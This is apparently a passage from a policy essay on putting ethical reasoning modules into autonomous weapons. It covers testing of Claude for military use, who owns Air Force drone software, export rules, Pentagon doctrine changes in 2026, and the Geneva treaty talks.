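The two sides disagree less about weapons than this suggests. Claude's reliability is a question of fact, and it affects whether a use is lawful, because the laws of war prohibit weapons that can't distinguish fighters from civilians. If tests showed that Claude flagged as many civilians as fighters in a crowded town, using it to choose targets there would probably be unlawful, so "all lawful uses" wouldn't cover it. The practical dispute is therefore over who runs the tests and whose results count. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before the military uses it.

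It would make sense for the government to write an ethical module's legal rules and for the manufacturer to state how often the module gets them wrong. The manufacturer should be free to refuse to sell the module for uses where it fails, and the government should be free to buy from someone else. Neither represents the people most at risk, since foreign civilians don't vote in American elections or buy shares in the supplier. This is a reason to let independent testers check the error rate and to prevent any one official from controlling the legal rules.

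### Who owns the software

Control of a module also depends on who may change the software around it. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Companies write the software that flies the missions, and the government owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of standard connections between that software and the aircraft. In 2026 the Air Force was testing Collins software on a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software on an Anduril aircraft.

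The government can own the connections without owning the programs that use them. Under the Pentagon's usual contract rules, its rights depend mainly on who paid for the work. If the government paid for all of it, it can change and share the software freely. If the company and the government shared the cost, at first the government can normally do so only for its own purposes. If the company paid, the government gets much narrower rights and may never receive the source code. The Army is in a stronger position with the Robotic Technology Kernel, which the government owns.

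The Air Force presents its architecture as a way to replace one supplier's software with another's. It could also be a good place for an ethical module. The Air Force could require every plan to pass through a module it owned before reaching the aircraft, whichever company had written the planner. This would require a standard message describing the target and the reasons for the attack, but not the companies' source code. Such a module would achieve much of what Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want from an ethical substrate, though it would still rely on the company's software to describe the target accurately.

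Foreign buyers usually have less control. Most countries that fly the American F-35 fighter can load data about local threats but don't receive the source code. Israel negotiated the right to add some of its own software and equipment. American export law also requires buyers to get consent before they transfer a weapon or use it for a purpose outside the agreement. Such a buyer would probably need the exporter's help to install an ethical module, but would also find it hard to remove one.

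Cheap drones are different because an exporter can't lock a module into a drone whose user can replace all its software in an afternoon. Ukrainian forces, for example, have used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that anyone can download and change.

### American policy since April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

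The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide them. It keeps commanders responsible for following the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, while the new chapter is about the future, so both can be true.

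Bloomberg's account gives no sign that the doctrine calls for an ethical reasoning module. The closest idea comes from some targeting experts, who hope software could check a proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check would be far easier to build than a module that judges proportionality.

A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, which then still required the reviews in Directive 3000.09. As reported, the memorandum didn't require an embedded module. The revised policy could add that requirement, or it could weaken the reviews that would test such a module.

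The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials must discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and name a commander by 7 January 2027. They want it to start operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

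The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons quickly, with no mention of ethical controls. But the planners want the command to have its own powers to buy equipment. A single large buyer could require a common module in every contract, which a university laboratory could not do. The command could equally reject a module because it would slow production.

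### The treaty talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and in March 2026 Human Rights Watch urged governments to strengthen a draft that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others. By December there was still no treaty, and governments had two more years of drafting ahead.

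The talks have focused on human judgment and control, and on limits such as where a weapon may operate and for how long. They have not produced a requirement for an embedded ethical module. A module could help a state enforce these limits, for example by blocking any attack outside an agreed area, but a state could also enforce them with a simple timer and a map.

A treaty that required modules would be hard to enforce, because a robot's owner could install different code the day after an inspection. Remote attestation could help, but a government would have to let its rivals, or an inspectorate they trusted, check what code its weapons were running.
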